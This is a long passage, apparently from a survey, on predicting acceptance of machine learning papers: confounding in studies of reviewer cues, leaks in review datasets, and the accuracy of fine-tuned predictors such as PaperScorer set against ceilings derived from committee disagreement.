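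2. Another part reads the review and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
3. A final layer combines the abstract's prediction with the review's vector and predicts the recommendation again. Training reduces the errors of both predictions. The part that reads the review can improve the result only by using information that the abstract does not already supply.
4. That part gives every word an attention weight, which measures how much the word contributes to the vector. The 50 words with the highest average weights form the list.

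An ordinary model that did not use the abstract had "gan", "variational", "lda" and "theorem" in its list. The adjustment removed all four but kept "novelty", "carefully" and "convince". It did not remove every technical term, since "adagrad", a training algorithm, also stayed.

Fytas and colleagues then measured how much each list adds to the abstract's predictions. They fitted one logistic regression on the abstract and another on the abstract plus the listed words, and took the difference in prediction error. The difference was 0.025 for the ordinary list and 0.091 for the deconfounded one. The F1 score with both abstract and words rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The test set has only about 130 reviews, so that rise corresponds to roughly five reviews.

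The method assumes that subject is the only confounder, that the abstract reveals the subject, and that the language model extracts it from the abstract. The first assumption is doubtful for ICLR 2017, where reviewers could see the authors' names and may have favoured famous ones. The lists also describe what reviewers write about, which differs from what influences their scores. A reviewer may use "carefully" to praise an experiment or to ask for a better one, and neither use shows whether a longer paper or an extra equation would have raised the score.

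A simple model given only the average reviewer score predicted the final ICLR decision with 95% accuracy. The chairs mostly followed the reviewers, so a surface feature that affects decisions probably does so by affecting the reviewers' scores.

### Theorems and fashionable titles

In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) applied a similar idea to features of the manuscripts themselves, asking how much a theorem or a fashionable word in the title changes a paper's chance of acceptance.

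Raw acceptance rates can mislead. In a made-up collection of 100 theoretical and 100 applied papers, committees accept 40% of the theoretical papers and 20% of the applied ones, whether or not a paper has a theorem. If 80 of the theoretical papers and 20 of the applied ones contain theorems, committees accept 36% of papers with theorems and 24% of papers without. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the subject and disappears when we compare papers within each subject.

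Real collections have no clean subject labels, so Veitch and colleagues used the abstract as a substitute. They trained BERT, a language model, to estimate from an abstract the probability that the paper contains a theorem and its probability of acceptance with and without one. During training the model also continued to fill in hidden words, which helped it keep a general grasp of language. For each paper with a theorem, they subtracted the estimated probability of acceptance without one from the probability with one, then averaged the differences. A second version averages over all papers and gives more weight to those that look likely to contain a theorem. They dropped papers whose estimated probability of having a theorem was above 97% or below 3%, because such papers have almost no counterparts to compare them with.

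One study used PeerRead's 11,778 arXiv papers. It counted a paper as having a theorem if the word "Theorem" appeared in it, and a title as fashionable if it contained "deep", "neural", "embed" or "adversarial net".

The raw gap for theorems was 21 percentage points, and the adjusted estimates were 16 and 18. For fashionable titles, the raw gap was 8 points and the adjusted estimates were −3 and −2. The standard deviations, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, were one or two points. The fashionable title words therefore seem to have been markers of neural network research, which did well in those years, and adding one to a paper on another subject would probably not have helped.

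The theorem estimate is harder to trust because it requires the abstract to contain everything that influences both whether a paper has a theorem and whether it is accepted. An abstract shows the topic of the work much better than its quality. If careful researchers prove more theorems and also do better research in ways their abstracts do not show, the estimate is too high. The estimate also requires the model to extract the relevant information from the abstract and to estimate probabilities accurately.

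Veitch and colleagues tested the method on simulated outcomes, where they knew the true effect. In one test the true effect was 6 points, the raw gap was 14, and their method gave estimates of 7 and 9. However, the simulated confounder was the fashionable title, which is easy to infer from an abstract. In another simulation, which used Reddit comments, they made part of the confounder impossible to infer from the text. The estimates got worse as that part grew, but were always closer to the truth than the raw gap. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) tests a newer method on the same theorem question, but its setting is also partly simulated, so it adds no evidence about real committees.

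The inferred rejections also bias the comparison, and adjusting for the abstract may not fix this. Surveys, project reports and drafts for other outlets count as rejected, and few of them contain theorems, so theorems would look helpful even if reviewers ignored them. In the regressions by Konan and colleagues, which hold length and mathematical notation fixed, words such as "Theorem" had almost no weight. Some of the 16 to 18 points may therefore reflect length or mathematical content in general.

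### Two reviewers, one paper

Paper quality is hard to adjust for because nobody can measure it directly, but comparing reviewers of the same paper holds it constant. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* to test whether reviewers favour papers that cite their work. They took submissions to ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation, that had at least one reviewer whose work the paper cited and at least one whose work it did not. They compared the two groups' scores, adjusting for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in the paper.

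At EC, citing a reviewer's work raised that reviewer's score by an estimated 0.23 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, the main analysis gave an estimate of 0.16 points on a six-point scale. A stricter analysis, which matched reviewers on every characteristic, gave 0.42 but covered only 60 submissions. One extra point from one reviewer moved a submission up the ranking by 11% on average, so an extra 0.23 points would move it up by two or three percent.

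An uncited reviewer might have a fair reason to give a lower score if the paper should have discussed their work. The EC review form asked about missing citations, and Stelmakh and colleagues checked the 110 cases in which a reviewer reported one. They found only three where the reviewer's own work was missing and the omission justified a lower score, and they removed those submissions. The study is observational, so cited reviewers may be more lenient for some reason that the adjustments don't account for.

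A paper that cites more people is more likely to cite one of its reviewers. Acceptance predictors are not given the reviewers' identities, but some of the weight they place on the number of works a paper cites could come from reviewers favoring papers that cite them.

### Experiments that change the text

Randomised experiments avoid confounding by assigning versions to readers at random. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had two professional editors make 30 papers by economics PhD students easier to read. The editors spent about six hours on each paper and asked the students to confirm that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and none saw both versions of the same paper.

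The economists rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. This is the most direct evidence here that presentation changes experts' judgement of whole papers. It is less clear that this is a bias, because clearer writing may have helped the economists see what the research had achieved. They also spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to a first screening than to a full review. Feld and colleagues note that a 1980 experiment with rewritten conclusions from four management papers found the opposite effect.

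Their guideline told the editors to prefer simple, familiar words. The economists therefore rewarded edits toward simpler wording, whereas in PeerRead the harder-to-read papers did better. Economists may differ from machine learning reviewers, but the result makes it less likely that difficult prose itself got the PeerRead papers accepted.

The closest experiment on equations is *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), which showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two abstracts from published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. One of the two, chosen at random, had an extra sentence with an equation that made no sense in the context. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. People with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, but people with degrees in mathematics, science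 or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Machine learning reviewers mostly resemble the last group, so the experiment gives little reason to think that decorative equations impress them.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of length using reviews instead of papers. They chose one review for each of ten submissions to NeurIPS 2022 and padded it by repeating the headings of the review form, copying the paper's abstract and restating the reviewer's summary in other boxes. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding information. They then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

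Goldberg and colleagues report that the padded reviews received an average rating of 4.29 on a seven-point scale, against 3.73 for the originals. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review is higher than one of its original about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The largest gain, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was on whether the review covered everything it should. The gain for understanding the paper was 0.25. Readers apparently took length as a sign of completeness and did not check what the extra words contained.

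That shortcut could apply to papers too, but reviewers read a paper more closely than a review of it, and conference page limits keep authors from tripling the main text.

### Which cues move reviewers

Only two of the cues, clear prose and a citation of the reviewer's own work, have fairly direct evidence that they raise paper scores. The evidence that theorems raise scores depends on the abstract being a good enough proxy for a paper's subject and quality. Length has the largest weight in Konan and colleagues' regressions, but its only experimental support comes from experiments on reviews, not papers.

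| Cue | Association with acceptance or scores | Evidence that it moves reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the reviewer's work | +0.23 on a five-point scale at EC | comparison of reviewers of the same paper |
| Clear prose | direction differs between studies | randomised experiment, in economics |
| Theorems | +21 points | +16 to +18 points after adjusting for the abstract |
| Length | largest regression weight | randomised experiment, on reviews only |
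| Equations | +0.054 with contribution scores | randomised experiment, no clear effect on technically trained readers |
| Fashionable title words | +8 points | −2 to −3 points after adjusting for the abstract |
| Code or data | +11 points | correlation only |
| Tables, figures and recent references | correlations of about 0.1 or less | correlation only |

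## Audits of the datasets

Most machine learning conferences review papers anonymously, so authors add their names only after acceptance. If a dataset combines the final copies of accepted papers with the submitted copies of rejected ones, a model can reach almost 100% accuracy just by checking for names under the title. Regression weights and correlations will not expose this leak unless someone counts the names. Researchers audit the files for leaks by measuring how often traces of a paper's history, such as author names, appear in accepted and in rejected papers.

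### Acceptance from the look of the page

*Deep Paper Gestalt* (Huang, 2018) trained a classifier to tell good papers from bad ones by appearance alone. The good examples were 5,618 papers from two leading computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, from 2013 to 2018. Huang had no access to rejected submissions, so the bad examples were 1,503 papers from workshops held alongside those conferences. Huang arranged the first eight pages of each paper in a grid and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 6,000 pixels per page, too few for readable text. Huang then took a network already trained to classify photographs and trained it further on the papers from 2013 to 2017.

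The network classified 92% of the 2018 papers correctly, compared with 80% for always answering "conference". With a cautious threshold, it rejected 50% of the workshop papers (about 123 of 247) and 0.4% of the conference papers (about 4 of 978). Huang calculated that the same filter would have removed 1,115 of the submissions CVPR rejected in 2018 before review, along with four accepted papers. Huang acknowledges that this calculation assumes rejected submissions look like workshop papers.

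Workshop papers may differ from conference papers in format. The public copies carry a header that differs between the two, and when Huang left the headers on, the network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test papers, so Huang removed them. Some workshops also had shorter page limits, such as six pages including references, so Huang dropped every paper with fewer than seven pages.

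Page count could still reveal a paper's label. Huang added a blank page to seven-page papers to fill the eight-page grid, and kept papers whose last page was partly empty. Heatmaps of the regions that led the network to reject papers mostly highlighted these incomplete pages. The network also gave Huang's own paper a 97.4% chance of being bad, which Huang attributed to the same flaw.

A rule that checked for a full last page would reproduce the headline result exactly if half of the workshop papers and only 0.4% of the conference papers ended early. Huang does not report those shares, and the heatmaps also highlighted other regions, such as the place where a first-page figure was missing. But people who submit to CVPR usually aim for its page limit, whether or not their paper is accepted, so the filter would probably catch far fewer than half of the real rejections.

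Konan and colleagues criticise the dataset because page count and headers alone could separate its classes. Their criticism is fair for page count, but they do not mention that Huang had removed the headers and the shortest papers. They also used cleaner data to test whether appearance predicts acceptance.

### Traces left in the files

Konan and colleagues audited two other public datasets. The first contains the 500 ICLR 2022 submissions that *The AI Scientist* (2024) used to test its automatic reviewer, part of a system that also writes machine learning papers. The second contains the 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected to train the DeepReviewer models. Konan and colleagues also audited their own unprocessed ICLR 2024 files and the ICLR years they finally used. They searched each paper's text for six traces, five of which appear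 below. Each cell gives the percentage of accepted papers with the trace, then the percentage of rejected papers.

| Trace | *The AI Scientist*, 2022 | Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Konan and colleagues, unprocessed 2024 | Konan and colleagues, years used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author names | 100.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
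| LaTeX or Markdown source | 0.0 / 0.0 | 78.7 / 41.2 | 53.0 / 37.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 |
| Affiliation before the abstract | 53.8 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 51.1 / 0.04 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Acknowledgements section | 74.5 / 2.8 | 16.4 / 2.8 | 4.9 / 2.8 | 73.9 / 1.7 | 0.92 / 1.73 |
| GitHub link in the abstract | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 22.5 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

These percentages show how accurate a model could be using a single trace. On a balanced test set, a rule that accepts every paper with the trace and rejects the rest has an accuracy equal to the average of the share of accepted papers that have it and the share of rejected papers that lack it. For author names in the 2022 data, that is (100 + 99.4)/2, or 99.7%. For source code in the 2024 DeepReview data, it is (78.7 + 58.8)/2, or about 69%. The best model that Konan and colleagues trained on whole papers scores 68%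 on their cleaned ICLR data, so a rule based on one accidental formatting trace can be about as accurate as a model trained on the full text.

The source leak probably came from a choice about file formats. Zhu, Yang and colleagues used a paper's original LaTeX when arXiv had it and otherwise converted the PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format. LaTeX is the typesetting language most of these papers are written in, and its commands for equations and citations stayed in the text. Authors probably post accepted papers on arXiv more often than rejected ones, which would explain why the commands are more common in accepted papers. The acknowledgements also suggest this explanation, since authors leave them out of anonymous submissions.

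### Leaks in training and leaks in testing

In the ICLR 2024 part of the DeepReview training set, 37.8% of papers were accepted. If the audit's percentages hold there, 54% of papers with LaTeX commands were accepted, compared with 18% of those without. A model that learned only this leak would give every new paper it received as a PDF an 18% chance of acceptance. The test set is a random sample of the same collection, so the leak would also raise the model's test score. Cleaning the test set afterwards would reveal the model's reliance on the leak but wouldn't remove it.

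The audit does not show how much DeepReviewer uses this cue. Konan and colleagues tested its larger version on their own cleaned ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, which lack the cue. It scored 64.9%, so it had learned something else as well. That score may be too high, because some of the test papers may have been in the training data. Konan and colleagues describe DeepReviewer as trained on papers up to ICLR 2024, but Zhu, Yang and colleagues list 9,247 ICLR 2025 papers in their training data. How much DeepReviewer uses the cue also matters for the comparison of automated research systems in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*.

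The reviewer in *The AI Scientist* is GPT-4o with a prompt, so it had no way to learn that names went with acceptance in this dataset. It averaged 65% accuracy over accepted and rejected papers, far below the 99.7% that a check for names would give. A leak can inflate the reviewer's reported score but doesn't change the reviewer itself, and retesting it on matching versions would correct the score.

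Some inflation is still plausible. The accepted papers were final copies, which authors had improved after review, and a language model might favour famous names. Final ICLR copies can also name the venue in the page header. *The AI Scientist* compares the reviewer's 65% with 66% for human committees and calls the result human-level. If the final copies raised the reviewer's result by only a few points, that claim would no longer hold. The same papers were also used to choose the prompt and the score above which the reviewer accepts a paper, so a leak could affect these settings even without training.

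Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether names affect the scores that language models give papers. Two models reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers without author details, with prestigious affiliations and with invented obscure ones. In these three conditions, one model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. This is weak evidence that names have no effect, because the models barely responded to quality either. On text alone, they gave every group of papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

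A prompted reviewer's test score can also rise because the model has memorized decisions from its training data. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked a later version of the AI Scientist reviewer for this in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which its training data might have covered, and 66% on papers from 2025, which came after its training data ended. The margins of error are three or four points, so memorization raised the score little if at all. The comparison cannot detect a leak from final copies, which could raise the scores in both periods.

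Konan and colleagues examined memory more directly. Given only the title, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the decisions on 30% of a sample of ICLR 2025 papers and 7% of a 2026 sample. Its training data ran to December 2025, after the 2025 decisions but before the 2026 ones. But across all the prompts they tried on ICLR papers, the decisions it claimed to remember were no more accurate than guesses after accounting for its tendency to answer "accept". It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised (58%) than on papers it did not (65%).

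### Why masking the names was not enough

Konan and colleagues tried to make the final copies of accepted ICLR 2024 papers match the rejected submissions. They deleted names, code links and other identifying details from the text and painted the same regions white in the page images. Their image-based model was still unusually accurate on that year's papers, and they left ICLR 2024 out of their collection.

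The remaining cue was the position of the text. A block of authors and affiliations usually takes more room than the placeholder in an anonymous submission, so it pushes the abstract and introduction down the page. Painting over the names in white does not move the text back up. Konan and colleagues found that the introduction began at roughly the same height in accepted and rejected papers in every year except 2024. The researchers suggest that inserted GitHub links and the white gaps themselves also contributed. The masking caused few problems for text-only models, since extracted text does not record positions.

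The arXiv collection avoids this problem, because recompiling a paper lays out every page afresh and a missing author block leaves no gap.

A count of the six traces would probably have found no problem in the masked 2024 papers, because the names and links had been removed. Konan and colleagues found the layout leak because acceptance in one year seemed too easy to predict. Their audit table covers only ICLR papers and cannot rule out cues that they did not count.

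They also trained and tested an image-based model on papers with the pages in reverse order, and its accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 67.2%. The model therefore does not depend much on page order. Each page kept its layout, though, so reversing the pages would not remove a leak like the one in 2024.

### What may survive the cleaning

Konan and colleagues acknowledge several remaining weaknesses in their collections. Others can be inferred from their method, but nobody has yet tested the collections for them.

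**Revisions during review.** ICLR authors can upload new versions of a paper while discussing it with reviewers, and Konan and colleagues acknowledge that their ICLR copies may contain such revisions, some marked in coloured text. Accepted papers may contain more of these revisions, because authors with borderline scores have more reason than those with hopeless scores to add the experiments that reviewers request. From 2021 onwards, ICLR allowed revised papers one or two more pages than submissions, although part of the extra room was for items such as ethics statements.

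Suppose that accepted and rejected papers both average 6,000 words at submission, and that 80% of the accepted papers but only 40% of the rejected ones gain 500 words during review. The accepted papers then end up 200 words longer on average. Some of the large weight on length in the ICLR regression could come from text that was added because of the reviews.

Refitting the regression on original submissions would test the idea. In *Re2*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the use of revised papers a fatal problem in most earlier review datasets. They collected 19,926 papers from 24 conferences and 21 workshops, taking the last version that authors uploaded before each deadline.

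The organisers of ICLR 2026 cut the discussion period short, which probably left authors less time to revise. Konan and colleagues' image-based model was 70.9% accurate on 2025 papers and 66.5% accurate on 2026 papers, as one would expect if revisions had been helping it. But the gap between reviewers' scores for accepted and rejected papers also narrowed that year, from 1.67 points to 1.44, which would make the decisions harder to predict.

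Original submissions are becoming harder to find. Konan and colleagues list no public ones for ICLR after 2023. For 2026, the version a researcher gets depends on the download date. Konan and colleagues saved the papers before the final copies appeared, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) did the same for 50 papers after the decisions. Alharbi found that final copies had replaced the reviewed versions of accepted papers, and could recover only 16 reviewed versions from the Internet Archive for a conference with 19,814 submissions.

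Konan and colleagues acknowledge that their arXiv collection includes accepted papers uploaded after review, and recompiling these papers keeps whatever their authors added. They still attribute the extra content, figures and citations in accepted papers to real differences in content, not to mismatched files. That conclusion is doubtful for arXiv, where later additions would produce the same pattern.

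One of their experiments gives weak evidence of this effect. Their ICLR-trained model recognised 69.2% of accepted papers in the ICLR collection and 78.3% of accepted ICLR papers in the arXiv collection, while the rate for rejected papers hardly changed (67.4% and 69.5%). Later additions would produce this pattern by making accepted papers easier to recognise, but the arXiv figure comes from about 50 accepted papers, so the difference could be due to chance.

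**Inferred rejections.** Kang and colleagues note that some of their "probably-rejected" arXiv papers may have appeared at workshops or other venues. When they checked their labels, they found one accepted paper they had missed, whose title had changed. Konan and colleagues also match papers to proceedings by title, and describe the resulting rejections as weak, unconfirmed labels.

Wrongly inferred rejections can raise or lower measured accuracy. Suppose a predictor correctly classifies 70% of accepted papers and 70% of truly rejected ones, but 20% of the inferred rejections are wrong. If those are accepted papers whose titles changed, the predictor labels only 30% of them "reject", and its accuracy on a balanced test falls from 70% to 66%. If they are unfinished drafts that nobody submitted, and the predictor labels 95% of them "reject", its accuracy rises to 72.5%.

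The arXiv results look more like the second case. The noisier arXiv labels should make prediction harder, yet the best model scores 77.5% on arXiv and 68.3% on ICLR. The arXiv collection is larger, but a model trained on an arXiv sample about the size of the ICLR collection still scores 71.5%. On papers in the template of AAAI, a general AI conference, accuracy is close to 90%, about ten points above the rough 80.2% ceiling that Konan and colleagues calculated from committee disagreement. The general language models score close to chance on these papers.

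They rule out length as the reason, since accepted and rejected AAAI papers are equally long, but offer no other explanation. The ceiling comes from a different conference and may not apply to AAAI. Still, a leak or many papers that were never submitted to AAAI would explain the result better than unusually predictable reviewers.

Konan and colleagues had a good reason to remove the reference list, because self-citations can identify the authors, and Alharbi removed it too. Cutting the appendix along with it has two likely consequences.

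Cutting the text after the references to remove appendices can affect a model in two ways. First, the model cannot see proofs and extra experiments that may have persuaded reviewers, so it has to rely more on the main text, including mentions of an appendix. Second, the cut may be uneven, because an appendix placed before the references stays in the dataset. The longest remaining documents have 33 pages, three times the highest ICLR limit for revised papers, so some of them probably include appendices. The word count would then depend partly on where authors put their appendices.

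| Concern | What Konan and colleagues acknowledge | What is inferred from their method |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions during review | ICLR papers may contain them | accepted papers may contain more, which would add to the weight on length |
| Uploads after review | accepted arXiv papers include them | added material may make these papers easier to recognise |
| Inferred rejections | the labels are weak and unconfirmed | drafts that nobody submitted may raise measured accuracy |
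| Cut at the references | they remove everything from that point | some appendices survive, depending on where authors put them |

### Questions to ask of a dataset

A reader can check most of these problems from a paper's methods section or from a sample of its files.

- **Which version of each paper is in the dataset?** The answer should be the same for accepted and rejected papers, and the best version is the one reviewers first read. "The PDF on OpenReview" is not specific enough, because that file can change after the decision.
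- **Did every paper go through the same conversion?** A mixture of LaTeX source and converted PDFs is a warning sign, even when the text looks clean.
- **How do the researchers know that a paper was rejected?** If they inferred it, they should contact the authors of a random sample and report how many had submitted the paper and had it turned down.
- **How well does each simple trace predict the label by itself?** The two percentages for each trace are enough to work this out. Traces should include length, file size and the position of the first heading as well as names.
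- **Is one year or venue much easier than the others?** A sudden jump, or a score above what committee disagreement allows, calls for a look at the files before anyone credits the model.
- **Does the model still work on papers from another source?** Konan and colleagues' ICLR-trained model falls from 68.3% to 64.2% on the full arXiv collection, and their arXiv-trained model falls from 77.5% to 60.7% on ICLR. Differences between fields and conferences could cause such drops, but so could cues that exist in only one collection.
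- **What did the cleaning remove, and did it remove the same things from both classes?** Masked regions leave gaps, and a cut at a fixed heading removes different amounts from different papers.

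## Neural predictors trained on whole papers

A neural network that takes a whole manuscript as input needs no list of features, because training determines which patterns in the text or page images affect its predictions. Such networks are more accurate than classifiers built on counts, but the cues they use are much harder to identify.

*Structure-Tags Improve Text Classification for Scholarly Document Quality Prediction* (Maillette de Buy Wenniger, van Dongen and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt using PeerRead's arXiv papers. It trained a network that summarises each sentence and then combines the summaries. The network reached 81.8% accuracy on language-processing papers, where always predicting "reject" scores 68.9%. On artificial intelligence papers, it was less accurate than always predicting "reject" (89.6% against 92.2%). A much simpler model, which averaged the numerical representations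 of all the words and so ignored their order, had almost the same AUC on the language-processing papers (0.740 against 0.745).

Large language models have since replaced these networks. The best-documented example is PaperScorer, a family of models that Konan and colleagues trained on their cleaned ICLR and arXiv collections.

### Training on a single word

Konan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, meaning they trained it further on a narrower task. They mostly used a version with seven billion parameters. One fine-tuned model receives the paper's extracted text, including formulas and tables but no figures, and another receives a screenshot of every page. The model must answer "Accept" or "Reject" to a short prompt about whether the conference will accept the paper.

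For each training paper, the procedure raises the probability that the model gives to the correct word. Reviews, ratings and explanations play no part. The acceptance score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

p(accept) = P("Accept") / (P("Accept") + P("Reject"))

If the model gives "Accept" a probability of 0.54 and "Reject" 0.36, the score is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a prediction of acceptance.

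Nearly all of the model's skill comes from this training. Before it, the text version labeled 99.9% of the ICLR test papers "Accept" and scored 49.9%, while the image version scored 54.1%.

Konan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of showing it the right word. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and earned 0.8 for a correct decision and 0.2 for using the required format. On ICLR, the version using images scored only 55.0% and the version using text only 56.1%. The models learned the format but kept accepting most papers. Konan and colleagues think that a single noisy accept-or-reject signal is too little to teach long chains of reasoning.

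### How accurate the predictions are

The main ICLR test uses 1,670 papers from 2025 and 2026, and the main arXiv test uses about 1,400 papers from 2024 to 2026. Both sets are balanced. Each PaperScorer model in the table was trained on papers from the same collection as its test papers.

| Model | Input | ICLR accuracy | ICLR AUC | arXiv accuracy | arXiv AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | images | 68.3% | 0.736 | 77.5% | 0.843 |
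| PaperScorer | text | 66.0% | 0.721 | 74.2% | 0.815 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google), prompted | images | 65.6% | 0.672 | 62.4% | 0.653 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google), prompted | images | 65.1% | 0.690 | 68.5% | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), prompted | images | 63.4% | 0.692 | 68.3% | 0.743 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic), as an agent | both | 61.2% | 0.711 | 60.7% | 0.739 |
| DeepReviewer, 14 billion parameters | text | 64.9% | 0.667 | 61.6% | 0.699 |

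On arXiv, PaperScorer beats the best general model by nine points. On ICLR, its lead over the best prompted model, Gemini-3-Flash, is only 2.7 points. Konan and colleagues tested the lead over the larger Gemini-3.1-Pro and found a 95% interval of 0.4 to 7.3 points. An interval of the same width around 2.7 would include zero, so the lead over Gemini-3-Flash may be due to chance. Newer general models have come out since and may do better.

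The ICLR lead also depends on training with papers from the same year's conference as the test papers. Konan and colleagues split the papers at random, so the model they tested on 2026 papers had already trained on thousands of other decisions from 2026. When they left 2026 out of the training data, the image model's accuracy on that year fell from 66.5% to 62.6%, while GPT-5.5 scored about 65%. Anyone forecasting a conference before its decisions come out can't train on that year's decisions, and PaperScorer has no clear advantage in that case.

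Accuracy on a balanced test can also misrepresent how a model would perform in use. On an ICLR sample with the real acceptance rate of 31.3%, the image model was right 65.6% of the time, while predicting rejection for every paper would have been right 68.7% of the time. The model's low accuracy here comes more from its cut-off than from how it ranks papers. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers each follow a bell curve, a stricter cut-off would give about 73%. At the original cut-off, 47% of the papers the model marked for acceptance had been accepted, and 82% of those it marked for rejection had been rejected.

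Konan and colleagues gave PaperScorer's prediction to Claude before it reviewed 500 ICLR papers, and Claude's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. But 70% of those papers were rejected, so always answering "reject" would have been almost as accurate.

PaperScorer does best on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, and is close to chance on those in the middle. It is right nearly 80% of the time on the one-third of ICLR papers where its confidence is at least 70%.

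### How loose the ceiling is

Konan and colleagues compare these results with the rough 80.2% ceiling that they derived from committee disagreement at NeurIPS. As the background on accuracy explained, *p* is a paper's chance of acceptance by a committee, and the NeurIPS experiment supplies the averages of *p* and *p*². The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Konan and colleagues pick a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, that matches both averages. Its parameters are about 0.39 and 1.10. Most papers then have little chance of acceptance, and a few have a very good one.
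2. A balanced test set contains more of the likely accepts than the original submissions did. In such a set, a paper with probability *p* is more likely to be an accepted one exactly when *p* is above the average of 0.26, so the best possible predictor answers "accept" for those papers.
3. Averaging that predictor's accuracy over accepted and rejected papers gives 80.2%.

With *m* for the average of *p*, steps 2 and 3 reduce to a short formula:

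best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (average distance of *p* from *m*) / (4*m*(1 − *m*))

The ceiling therefore depends on how far papers' chances typically lie from the average chance. The experiment instead measures how often two committees disagree, which determines the variance of *p* but not the shape of its distribution.

The 26% acceptance rate used as an input is also slightly off, because it is the rate for papers outside the experiment. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%) and that each committee accepted 22.7% of them on average. With 22.7%, the same method gives a ceiling of 78.6%.

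The shape of the distribution matters much more. All three distributions below match both the 22.7% acceptance rate and the 23.0% disagreement rate.

| Distribution of acceptance chances | Best accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|
| A smooth beta curve | 78.6% |
| 54% of papers have no chance, and the rest have a 49% chance | 84.9% |
| 27% have no chance, 8% are certain to get in, and the rest have a 23% chance | 67.2% |

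The last two are extreme cases, and the truth is probably between them. We cannot tell from the experiment alone whether PaperScorer's 68.3% is far below the limit or near it.

The lowest figure is also the accuracy of a second committee. In the experiment, a second committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the first had accepted and rejected 85.1% of those it had rejected, which averages to 67.2%. An ideal predictor can do at least as well as copying a second committee, so the ceiling cannot be lower.

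PaperScorer therefore predicts ICLR decisions about as well as another committee would, if ICLR committees are as consistent as those at NeurIPS. It need not judge papers as a committee does to reach this accuracy, because a committee's decision depends partly on which reviewers a paper gets, while a model trained on thousands of decisions can learn what committees do on average.

Two further problems affect the estimate. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores, which probably increased disagreement. PaperScorer uses the post-review version of each paper, which may contain changes that this committee asked for, while the calculation assumes that a predictor has no such information.

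### How much countable features could explain

Konan and colleagues' logistic regressions on 60 countable features reached 61.1% accuracy on ICLR. Comparing this with the neural models requires the same test papers, but they do not state which papers they used for the regressions. Their main neural results cover only 2025 and 2026. They also report the neural models' accuracy on the full ICLR test split, about 2,500 papers from all years, and it differs little from the accuracy on those two years.

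| Model on ICLR | Accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 countable features | 61.1% | 11.1 |
| Text, 2025 and 2026 | 66.0% | 16.0 |
| Text, all years | 67.0% | 17.0 |
| Images, 2025 and 2026 | 68.3% | 18.3 |
| Images, all years | 68.4% | 18.4 |

The countable features alone achieve 60% to 70% of the neural models' improvement over chance, whichever test set is right. On arXiv, where the regression scored 62.5%, they achieve about half.

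We can't conclude that 60% of what the image model learned is counting, because accuracy gains from separate sources of evidence do not add up. Each new source helps less than the last. If the countable features and the rest of the paper gave independent evidence, both following bell curves, the rest would have to reach about 65% accuracy by itself for the two together to reach 68.3%. That is more than the counts reach by themselves. However, the regression can only add up weighted features, and a neural network could get more out of the same counts by combining them in other ways.

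Konan and colleagues argue that simple shortcuts matter little because their regression weights are small. The largest, for length, is about 0.48, which they describe as "an order of magnitude below what PaperScorer achieves end-to-end". The two can't be compared directly, because a regression weight is a change in log-odds and PaperScorer's results are accuracies. On a common scale, the gap is much smaller. Under the bell-curve assumption, a score that separates the classes with 68.3% accuracy would have a standardised coefficient of about 1.05 if it were the only feature in a regression, a little over twice the weight of length. For the arXiv model, the coefficient is about 1.9, or four times the weight of length.

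Many small weights can also add up to a good prediction, as the 61.1% shows.

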